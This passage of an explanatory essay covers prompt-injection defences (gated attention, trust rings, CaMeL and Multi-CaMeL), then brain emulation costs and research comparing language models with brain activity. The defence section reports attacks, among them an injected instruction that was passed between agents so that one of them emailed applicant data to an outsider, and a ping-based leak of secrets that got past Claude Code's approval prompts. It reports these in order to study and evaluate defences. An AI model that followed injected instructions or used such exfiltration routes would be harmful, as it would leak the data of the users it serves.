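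where $\sigma_j$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether token $j$ is trusted, untrusted or part of the formatting. (It also depends on which kind of token is taking in the information.) Suppose a head gives equal weight to the employer's "summarise this" and the letter's "reply in French". With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the employer's words get $1/1.1$, or 91 percent, of the weight.

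Training sets the gates separately for each head, so a head that helps the model follow instructions can mostly block the letter while other heads still use the concert dates needed for the summary. If all the text has the same label, the gates cancel out and the model behaves exactly as it did before. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only 46,080 gate values.

To test the gates, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write injections. Its best attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time against GPT-OSS-20B without a defence and 85 percent against a version that developers had trained to resist injections, but only 10 percent against the gated version. The gated model scored 67.2 percent on the multiple-choice test with worked examples, about one point less than the original. An attacker with full access to the model's weights could still get through,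 but reaching a 50 percent success rate took about three times as much computing as it did against the undefended model.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) puts source labels into attention more forcefully. The software sorts tokens into four "rings": the operator's instructions, the model's own words, the user's words and other permitted text, and untrusted text. When the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, the attention score carries a penalty that starts large and is adjusted in training. Attention turns scores into weights exponentially, so a penalty of 5, for example, would cut a token's weight to $e^{-5}$ of its original value, less than 1 percent.

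Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters followed at most 0.03 percent of the injections in three sets of attacks unlike those in training. Attacks designed with full knowledge of one of these models succeeded about 1.5 percent of the time, down from about 50 percent.

These figures are less impressive because the researchers labelled only the stray instruction in the training examples as untrusted and treated the document around it as permitted text. For the choir's letter, the software would have to pick out the sentence about French in advance, which is what the assistant is supposed to do. If the software labelled the whole letter untrusted, the network would suppress the concert dates too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate untrusted text just as much as injected instructions.

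### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the network alone and protects the agent's plan of action. It builds on an idea from Simon Willison, who proposed in 2023 that one model should plan and act while another handles untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose an employer asks an agent to summarise the choir's letter and email the summary to a colleague:

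1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, gets a summary and emails it to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It opens the letter and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools, and stores the summary it writes.
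4. The interpreter keeps track of where every stored value came from. Before it uses a tool, it checks those values against security policies, such as a ban on sending private information to outsiders.

If the letter contained an instruction to email the members' bank details to a stranger, the agent wouldn't send them, because the program has no such step. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

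CaMeL could still produce a French summary. The quarantined model receives the request for a summary together with the letter, so it can confuse the two just as an ordinary language model can. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, points out that an injection reaching the quarantined model can only alter a stored value. That limit is valuable when the danger is a stolen password, but in the choir example the stored value is the summary itself. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with systems like CaMeL, which would make the quarantined model more likely to keep the letter's requests separate from the employer's.

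The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The planning model has to write its program before anyone opens the letter, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance and can't change the plan if the letter contains something unexpected. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss may keep shrinking.

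The same study tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent passes work to others. The table gives the share of 949 injection attempts that succeeded against each model. "Multi-CaMeL" is a version the researchers designed for teams.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
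| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so adding it helped them very little. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and the best reason to use CaMeL is to protect against attacks that aren't known yet.

The few attacks that succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent individually all exploited a gap between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent did not act on the instruction, but copied it along with the summary into a message to the agent that handles notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from the coordinating agent and sent the email.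 Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. This lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

### What separation leaves unsolved

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat the model inside an agent as untrusted and enforce security outside it, as CaMeL does. It also describes problems that would remain even if a model could separate instructions from data.

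False data can do damage even when it contains no instructions. If a forged invoice contains the wrong account number, an agent can follow its employer's instructions perfectly and still pay a thief.

Some tasks also require an agent to follow instructions found in data. A programmer's agent, for example, has to follow the instructions in a manual. If the employer hands over the choir's letter and says "please deal with this", the assistant should reply in French, because the employer has now given the secretary's request some authority. A model that never acts on anything in a letter would get this wrong. The paper compares the problem to a web browser loading new code from a website. Browsers can check where the code came from and restrict what it may do, but agents don't yet have reliable ways to do the equivalent.

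Someone also has to write the security policies. A rule such as "don't share sensitive information" is easy to state, but software can't enforce it without a definition of "sensitive", which changes with the task. Developers can use a language model to translate the rule into code, but then they have no proof that the translation is right.

Keeping track of sources also gets difficult. When a model combines several texts, the software can't determine which of them influenced the answer, so it has to label the answer with all of them. After a few steps, almost everything carries almost every label and the labels stop being useful, a problem the researchers call "label explosion".

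Finally, people make mistakes when they configure or supervise the system. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but its developers had let it run ping without asking. An attacker could use ping to leak secrets by hiding them in the address it looked up.

An emulated secretary would probably handle "please deal with this" well, since people understand such requests. Emulation wouldn't help much with the other problems. The secretary could still be fooled by a forged invoice, and its brain would mix information from everything it had read, so the software would still have to label its answers with all those sources. Companies already limit which accounts a human secretary can use, and they would have the same reasons to limit an emulated one.

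### How would an emulated secretary do?

An accurate emulation would have the weaknesses of the person it copied as well as the strengths. It should be very good at noticing that the request for French was meant for somebody else, but much worse at spotting a convincing message from a fake finance director. Many hospital employees fell for simulated phishing emails in the study by Ho and colleagues, and an emulation of one of them would be no more careful.

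The emulation might even do slightly worse than the original. A human assistant hears the employer's voice and holds the letter, and these cues may help the assistant tell the employer's instructions from the letter's contents. The emulation would lose these cues if the operators delivered everything as text on one simulated screen. Nobody has measured how much people rely on such cues to separate instructions from data, so we don't know how much losing them would matter.

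A frozen emulation also could not learn from its mistakes. A human secretary who is fooled by a fake invoice will probably check the next one more carefully and warn the rest of the office. The operators of a frozen copy could give it a list of known tricks to read, but that would help only with tricks they had already noticed.

This lets attackers try the same trick repeatedly. If a trick has a 1 percent chance of working each time, independently of earlier attempts, the chance that it works at least once in 500 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3 percent. A human secretary would have raised the alarm long before then, but a frozen emulation that restarts from the same saved state each morning would not remember attempts from previous days.

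Independence is an assumption here. If the emulation always responded to the same message in the same way, repeating a failed trick would never work, so the attacker would have to keep changing it. But once a version worked, it would work on every identical copy in the same state. Suppose 1 percent of fake messages fool a given secretary. A message sent to 500 different people, each with a 1 percent chance of falling for it, will fool five on average. If the attacker instead sends it to 500 identical copies of one secretary, it will usually fool none of them, but one message in a hundred will fool all 500. The average is still five, but an attacker with a stolen copy can test messages on it privately until one works, then send that one to everyone.

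Random noise in the brain model would make the copies behave a little differently. Operators could also let the copies learn separately, if they had worked out how to model plasticity, or use copies of several people. Without such differences, asking another copy for a second opinion wouldn't be much use, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

Language models have the same problem, since millions of customers use identical weights. Attacks can also carry over between different models. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, an attacker trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 87 percent of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B. An emulation would therefore have no advantage over a language model in this respect. It might be at a disadvantage, because developers can retrain a language model after an attack, but nobody yet knows how to retrain a frozen copy of a person.

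### What would an hour of its work cost?

If an emulation ran on 20,000 AI chips and each cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be

$$20{,}000 \times \$2 = \$40{,}000 \text{ per hour},$$

or $80 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. Even this assumes that the engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the secretary's abilities. Keeping every synapse, along with the variables for long-term learning, would take about 62,000 chips and cost $124,000 an hour.

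A senior professional might cost an employer $200 an hour, so at human speed the emulation would be 200 times as expensive. If the same chips could run it at five times human speed, which may be close to the limit for this kind of hardware, an hour's worth of work would cost $8,000. That is still 40 times the cost of the professional, whose brain also has working plasticity.

The cost difference between an emulation and a language model is far larger. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens. At $10 to $30 per million output tokens, a leading language model would write it for 3 to 9 cents, plus the cost of any hidden reasoning. An emulated secretary who took three hours would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. Summarising the choir's letter might take the emulation ten minutes and cost about $6,700, while a language model could do it for less than a cent.

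A language model that mistakenly writes the summary in French isn't useful, however little it costs to run, so the comparison should include the cost of preventing that mistake. Developers could spend a lot on prevention before an emulation became competitive. The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a large language model that needs 8 to 16 chips. One copy could write the summary, another could check whether it followed any request in the letter, and the rest would be free for other work. The checker might miss the same mistakes as the writer, but it would need only 8 to 16 more chips.

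Engineers might make the emulation cheaper by training a smaller network to imitate it. That network would be a simulation of the secretary, so it could fail on unfamiliar letters in the same way as a model fitted to the secretary's old summaries. Cheaper computing would help more reliably. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of running the full emulation at human speed would fall from $40,000 to $200 an hour in about 15 years, though the language model would also be cheaper by then.

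## Do language models already process language as the brain does?

Developers train language models on text, without brain recordings, but researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict activity in the brain's language areas. If the two process language in much the same way, emulating a brain would add little to what language models already do with language. Its value for reading a letter would have to come from the brain's other abilities.

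### How researchers compare a model with a brain

Suppose a volunteer reads the choir's letter in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. Researchers give the same sentences to a language model and save the numbers that one of its layers computes. Many of these studies use GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers, each of which produces 1,600 numbers per token. The researchers then fit a linear map from the model to the brain:

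$$\hat y_v(s) = b_v + \sum_k w_{vk}\, h_k(s).$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the model's $k$-th number for sentence $s$, and $\hat y_v(s)$ is the predicted activity in voxel $v$, a small block of brain tissue. Fitting adjusts only the weights $w_{vk}$ and the constant $b_v$, not the language model itself. A study may have only a few hundred sentences to fit 1,600 weights per voxel, so researchers usually penalise large weights to keep the map from fitting noise in the recording.

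They then test the map on sentences they left out of the fitting. The score, often called a brain score, is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Even a perfect model of how people process language would score below 1, because the recording also reflects head movements, breathing and stray thoughts. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, do this by predicting one person's brain activity from that of other people who received the same sentences. They divide the model's score by this ceiling:

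$$r_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{r_{\text{model}}}{r_{\text{ceiling}}}.$$

If other people's brain activity predicts the volunteer's with a correlation of 0.4 and the model predicts it with a correlation of 0.3, the normalised score is 75 percent. A score of 100 percent means that the model predicts the volunteer's activity about as well as other people's brains do, which can still be a weak prediction if their correlation with the volunteer is low.

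A high score shows that a simple formula can extract information about brain activity from the model's numbers. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that the score doesn't show which of those numbers carry the information.

### The early results

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it reached the noise ceiling, the estimated highest score possible given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain also constantly predicts upcoming words. Untrained models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which suggested that their design was already somewhat brain-like.

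Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for those predictions directly. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded activity. The researchers could predict activity at 160 electrodes from numerical representations of the words, to some extent as early as 800 milliseconds before each word began. In a separate test, 50 people read the transcript and guessed each next word, correctly 28 percent of the time. The words they found easy to guess were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well (a correlation of 0.79). The researchers concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, register an error when the prediction is wrong, and represent a word differently depending on its context, but wrote that their internal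 mechanisms differ.

In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to control brain activity. They fitted GPT2-XL to people's brain responses to 1,000 sentences, then searched for new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses. In new volunteers, the sentences chosen to produce strong responses nearly doubled the response of the language areas compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen to produce weak responses almost eliminated it. This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more sentences of the same sort. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) calls it causal evidence that models and brains represent language in similar ways. The experiment shows that the sentences caused the predicted responses, but a model could predict those responses correctly while processing language differently from the brain.

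### What happens as models improve

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight open models, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. Each time, they measured how well the models predicted activity in the brain's language areas, using five sets of recordings. The predictions improved sharply until around 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or got slightly worse. The models' grammar also stopped improving early, but they kept improving on tests of world knowledge and reasoning.

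AlKhamissi and colleagues found that, early in training, a model that predicted text better also predicted brain activity better. The probability it gave each word was also a good predictor of how long 180 people had taken to read that word. Both relationships weakened as the models became better than people at guessing the next word. Model size made no reliable difference to how closely models resembled the brain when the researchers compared equal numbers of units from each model, although the paper's subtitle, *How LLMs Outgrow the Human Language Network*, might suggest that larger models resemble it less.

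A language model can become much more capable without becoming more like the brain's language areas. However, the evidence for this comes from fairly small models. Outside researchers can't run the same test on the leading commercial models because they can't examine those models' internal activity.

### TRIBE

Researchers at Meta have made better predictions by replacing the linear map with another neural network. In *TRIBE* (2025), d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues combined features from three existing networks, one each for text, sound and video, and trained the system to predict fMRI activity in people watching videos. The system came first in a competition for models of this kind, which 263 teams entered.

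The second version, TRIBE v2, uses more than 1,100 hours of brain recordings from 720 people. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained it on 25 of them and tested it on the other 695. On the best test recordings, its predictions had a correlation of almost 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for a typical member of the group. Running the model may therefore be a better way to find out how people generally respond to a film clip than scanning one more person, partly because a single person's recording contains a lot of noise.

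TRIBE v2 also reproduced the results of some classic language experiments. It predicted more activity in areas associated with grammar for complex sentences than for simple ones. Its predictions for sentences about emotional and physical pain differed in a region near the back of the temporal lobe that often responds when people think about other minds.

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes the model as a "digital twin of human neural activity". That is reasonable if the emphasis is on "activity", because the model predicts brain activity but can't write a reply. It takes its information about language from the numerical representations of text in Llama 3.2, an ordinary language model. Its predictions also have limited use so far beyond brain scans. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), the overall strength of the predicted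 activity did not predict which parts of videos viewers replayed.

### How much of the match is about language?

The most serious criticism concerns the recordings that Schrimpf's group used. In one dataset, people read short passages a sentence at a time. The group shuffled all the sentences before dividing them into fitting and test sets, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so two sentences read within seconds of each other produce similar recordings whatever they are about. A model could therefore predict the recording for a test sentence from those of its neighbours in the fitting set, without processing language as the brain does.

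*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the split between training and test data matters. The researchers built a model that contains no information about language and represents sentences as similar only if they are close together in the same passage. When they shuffled sentences between the training and test sets, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. When they kept each passage whole, so that every test sentence came from a passage not used in training, closeness within a passage could no longer help. GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity, but less than it had with shuffled sentences.

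They then asked how much of the remaining match very simple features could explain. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation in brain activity that a set of features predicts, the part of the language model's success that simple features account for is

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{LLM}}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

Suppose the language model predicts 10 percent of the variation, the simple features predict 9 percent, and the two together predict 10.5 percent. The language model adds only 1.5 points to what the simple features predict, so $\Omega$ is 85 percent.

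*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to all three sets of recordings. Each "fixed word vector" in the table is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same wherever that word appears.

| Recordings | People | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's success they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI while reading short passages | 10 | Sentence position, sentence length, fixed word vectors | Over 85% |
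| Electrodes while reading single sentences | 5 | Word position | Over 80% |
| fMRI while listening to stories | 5 | Position in the story, number of words | Nearly 100% |

The last figure is unreliable because GPT2-XL predicted almost nothing in those recordings. But the overall result undermines two of the 2021 conclusions. On these recordings, models that predicted the next word better no longer predicted brain activity better, unless the comparison included the fixed word vectors. Position and word counts also explained nearly all of the untrained model's success, so a brain-like design was not needed to explain it.

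AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided the shuffling problem by testing on new topics or stories, which halved the trained models' raw scores on the passages. Untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones. The researchers attribute this to the way the models' design combines information across words, and they found the best fit when the untrained network received information about each word's position. Hadidi and colleagues' analysis suggests a simpler explanation for this last result, that brain activity also varies with position.

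### What survives the criticism

In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, reviewed a preprint of Hadidi and colleagues' paper. He agreed with them about the shuffling but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field because of it. Most other groups had kept their test material separate, and some had found the link between word prediction and brain prediction in much larger samples, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people. He also thought the three contested sets of recordings were unusual because they are small and much of the material is less natural than a real story.

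Hadidi and colleagues largely accept this. They checked 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffling in only one. They also concede that position may sometimes reflect something linguistic, since a reader's understanding of a sentence builds up word by word. With so few recordings, a large model with thousands of features is at a disadvantage to a simple one.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that the match between models and brains persists when researchers reduce the models' activity to fewer dimensions or measure similarity differently. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a much more negative result. Jia required a model to beat scrambled versions of its own features, reproduce the similarities between one brain and another, and pass two further tests. None of the 146 comparisons passed all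 four, although some comparisons between brain recordings passed the tests that applied to them.

Jia's result is hard to interpret because the models' predictions had any positive correlation with the recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons, even before the stricter tests. Other studies routinely find positive correlations, so Jia's recordings, or the way Jia processed them, may not have been good enough to reveal a match.

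The match between language models and the brain is most likely real but smaller than the 2021 scores suggested. It is also unclear which aspects of language produce it. AlKhamissi and colleagues link it to grammar, whereas *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* attributes it mainly to word meanings. The second study used brain recordings from the short passages with shuffled sentences, and Hadidi and colleagues think those recordings can't separate the two explanations.

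### Similar predictions, different mechanisms

A language model could predict brain activity well without processing language as the brain does. Umbrella sales can predict a river's height because both depend on rainfall, not because shops work like rivers. Similarly, a model and a brain might both respond to a word's meaning, rarity and place in the sentence, but use that information quite differently.

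Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that language models fit brain data because learning to predict text requires them to discover many useful features of language, and the brain responds to many of the same features. If so, the fit is not evidence that the brain itself predicts words.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to be bad at predicting brain activity while keeping them good at predicting text. The models then did worse on language tasks, which suggests that the features that predict brain activity are also useful for those tasks. This result fits Antonello and Huth's explanation and the idea of a shared mechanism equally well.

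According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a language model and the brain share a mechanism or are only superficially correlated, partly because so little is known about how the brain processes language. An emulation would avoid this problem because it would copy the brain's own mechanisms.

### Language and thought use different parts of the brain

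Most of these studies cover only the language network, a set of areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers locate it in each person by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to something similar but meaningless, such as a list of made-up words. The network responds strongly to language and much less to music or arithmetic. People with brain damage confined to these areas can lose their language but still do mathematics, reason and work out what others are thinking.

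Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than for thought. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues apply the division between language and thought to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). They distinguish formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done in the world. In people, functional competence depends on brain networks outside the language areas, including those for demanding reasoning and for understanding other minds.

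Instruction-data separation seems to need both language comprehension and judgement about other people's goals. A model has to understand the choir's request for French replies and then judge that it doesn't apply to the summary. A model that writes the summary in French has evidently understood the request, so matching the brain's language network more closely might not help at all.

Emulating the language network alone would also not be enough, though it would be a much smaller project than emulating a whole brain. Such a model might understand every sentence of the letter but have no way to decide what to do about it. It would need at least the systems that track other people's intentions and the current task, and probably those for source monitoring.

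Some evidence suggests that language models differ from brains in how they handle social and emotional intelligence and common sense about the physical world. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that these two themes stood out among the brain responses GPT-2 XL failed to predict. The match improved after the researchers trained the model further on material about these themes, so the gap was at least partly due to training. But the model is old, and the people in the study were only following stories, which didn't require them to do anything.

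The most relevant experiment would have people read the same sentence once as their employer's request and once as part of a letter, then test whether a language model's activity predicts the difference in their brain activity. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. A 2026 review, *Linguistics and human brain*, notes that most studies have people read or listen passively, and that few look at conversation or at how people convey and recognise intentions. Models might do poorly on such a test, since Ye and colleagues found that models represent the source of a text mainly by its style.

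A model might still acquire good judgement in its own way. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models show how strong reasoning can come from language alone, though people, who have many abilities besides language, probably don't learn to reason that way. Models can also come to resemble other parts of the brain. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), language models specialised in a particular kind of thinking better predicted activity in the brain areas associated with that thinking.

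### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Behaviour is what matters in an assistant, and developers can try to match human behaviour without modelling the brain. The most ambitious attempt is *Centaur*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), which Nature published in 2025. They trained an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model further to predict each person's next choice in 160 psychology experiments. The training data consisted of written descriptions of the experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

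Centaur was better than psychologists' specialised theories of individual experiments at predicting the choices of people whose data were not used to train it. It could also predict choices in modified experiments, such as ones with a new cover story. Its internal activity predicted human brain activity better after the extra training, even though Binz and colleagues had used no brain recordings to train it.

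Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute that it models human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur includes no mechanism for how people arrive at their choices. The same method would work on almost any data with regular patterns, even if no mind produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that giving the same answers as people doesn't show that a system thinks, because a system that doesn't think could give those answers too.

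In one study, models that reason in writing before they answer wrote more on problems that took people longer, and the researchers saw this as a sign of human-like reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, reply that the correlation doesn't establish that the models reason like people. A hard crossword takes longer than an easy one for both a person and a program that tries every word in the dictionary, even though they solve it differently.

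These objections matter more to psychologists than to someone who wants a letter summarised. But Centaur, like any simulation, may fail in unfamiliar situations. Developers could apply the same method to office work by training a model to predict which requests experienced secretaries act on. They would need records of many thousands of these decisions, including unusual ones. Like an emulation, the model would reproduce the secretaries' mistakes unless developers first corrected them in the training data.

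## What are the arguments for and against building AI from the brain?

Nobody designed language models to resemble the brain, so whatever they share with its language areas came mostly from training on text. Advocates of brain-inspired AI want engineers to borrow from neuroscience deliberately. They point out that this has worked before and that brains still learn in ways machines don't, and some hope that a more human design would be safer. Sceptics reply that AI keeps overtaking people at hard tasks without deliberately copying the brain.

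### What AI has borrowed so far

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) traces much of modern AI to people who were trying to understand the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image. Research on how animals learn from rewards inspired reinforcement learning. John von Neumann also drew on what little neuroscientists knew about the brain in the 1940s when he developed the standard design of a computer.

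Demis Hassabis and three colleagues gave newer examples in a 2017 review in *Neuron*. DeepMind's network for playing Atari games stored its experiences and learned from them again later, much as the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays recent events during rest. Another DeepMind method makes the weights that mattered most for old tasks harder to change, as the brain seems to do with synapses that hold lasting memories. They also argued that neuroscience can support techniques engineers already use, because a technique that is also found in the brain is evidently compatible with general intelligence and worth pursuing.

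Some of these ideas owe less to neuroscience than they seem to. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a central method in reinforcement learning, in 1988. It grew out of psychology and the mathematics of planning. Neuroscientists reported only in 1997 that dopamine neurons behave much as the method would predict, so in this case AI helped to explain the brain.

Sceptics have also traced the origins of 20 major advances in neural networks between 1958 and 2022. They found strong links to neuroscience in only two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network. Five more have looser links, and 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The count is open to dispute, because the other 18 advances all build on the neural network. But both of the strongly linked advances date from before 1990, and Zador and colleagues agree that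 the two fields now exchange ideas much less often, which they call a missed opportunity.

### Do brains still have an advantage?

Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They argue that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of perceiving and moving, so once AI matched animals' abilities, the remaining step to human intelligence would be fairly small.

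AI has not developed in that order. Language models now prove theorems without first having learned the skills a mouse needs to live, which is strong evidence against the argument's claim about what abstract reasoning requires. The argument may still be right about physical work, because the best-known results of 2026 are in mathematics, programming and on-screen puzzles, which are little evidence of whether a robot could build a dam.

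**Unfamiliar situations.** In 2022 Zador and colleagues described AI as brittle because changing a few pixels in a video game could ruin a program's play. ARC-AGI-3 tests for a similar weakness with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard software and 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

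**Data.** A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Children need less partly because evolution has already shaped their brains. But the human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, far too little to hold what an adult knows, so it must mostly supply a good starting structure and good rules for learning. Advocates of brain-inspired AI hope to copy both.

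The comparison also overstates the child's advantage, because a child doesn't learn organic chemistry and 50 languages from those 100 million words. Still, no developer has reported training a leading model on close to that little text, so the gap seems to remain, and it matters most in subjects where little has been written.

**Energy.** Zador and colleagues contrast the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours it took to train GPT-3. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, so training GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much energy. However, developers train a model once, and millions of people can then use it.

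For written work, the brain may no longer have an advantage in energy used per task. If a person spends three hours on a 2,000-word memo, their brain uses about 60 watt-hours. Eight H100 chips draw about 5.6 kilowatts, so if they produce 50 tokens a second, they finish the memo in a minute and use 93 watt-hours. They would normally handle dozens of requests at once, which brings the memo's share down to a few watt-hours, although long hidden reasoning could push it back up.

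An emulation would use far more power than either. On 20,000 H100s it would draw 14 megawatts, about 700,000 times as much as the brain it copied. Brains save energy physically, because their neurons fire rarely and use little energy when silent. The energy argument therefore favours new chips that work more like neurons and counts against emulating a brain on ordinary chips.

**Continual learning** is probably the clearest remaining gap. People keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training. Agents get around this by saving notes and rereading them, which works for a fact, such as a choir's preference for replies in French, but less well for a skill that takes practice. Training the model on each new experience can overwrite older abilities.

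*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which argues for more brain-inspired research, warns that AI systems that keep learning are hard to certify and regulate. The version customers use might differ from the one a regulator approved. An assistant that learned from every letter it read could also learn from a malicious one, and the effect would last after the conversation ended.

### Aeroplanes and computing power

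People who doubt that AI needs to copy the brain often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Schons uses the same comparison to explain why a language model isn't a brain simulation, since it produces sentences differently from a brain.

The comparison with flight also gives some support to brain-inspired AI. The Wright brothers saw that birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and they built a flyer that did the same with cables. They copied this principle but not the flapping, and brain-inspired AI is meant to be similarly selective. However, aircraft designers can use a theory of flight to work out which features of a bird matter, and there is no comparable theory of intelligence. Zador and colleagues say that the greatest challenge for their programme is deciding which details of the brain AI can ignore.

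Sutton made a more general case in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of the task into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

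That conclusion rules out only some brain-inspired work. Sutton's warning would apply to a program that copied the brain's grammar areas one by one, but a general learning rule from neuroscience would fit his advice if it made better use of more computing power. Sutton's own field, reinforcement learning, began partly with the study of animal learning.

Recent results support the sceptics more directly. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). It published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional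 spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that the paper gives a counterexample and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

No brain model contributed to either result, as far as anyone has reported. The systems do depend on brains indirectly, because they learned from text that people wrote. They needed enormous amounts of it, and a design closer to the brain might have needed less. Copying more of the brain might therefore make AI cheaper and faster to build, but it's no longer plausible that AI must do so before it can reason at a high level.

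*NeuroAI and Beyond* replies that the success of existing designs can hide better alternatives. Companies have good reasons to improve the designs they already sell, and the paper argues that every major change of design began with researchers who were free to explore. That seems fair, though such freedom doesn't have to come from a university, since researchers at Google introduced the transformer.

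### Would AI built from the brain be safer?

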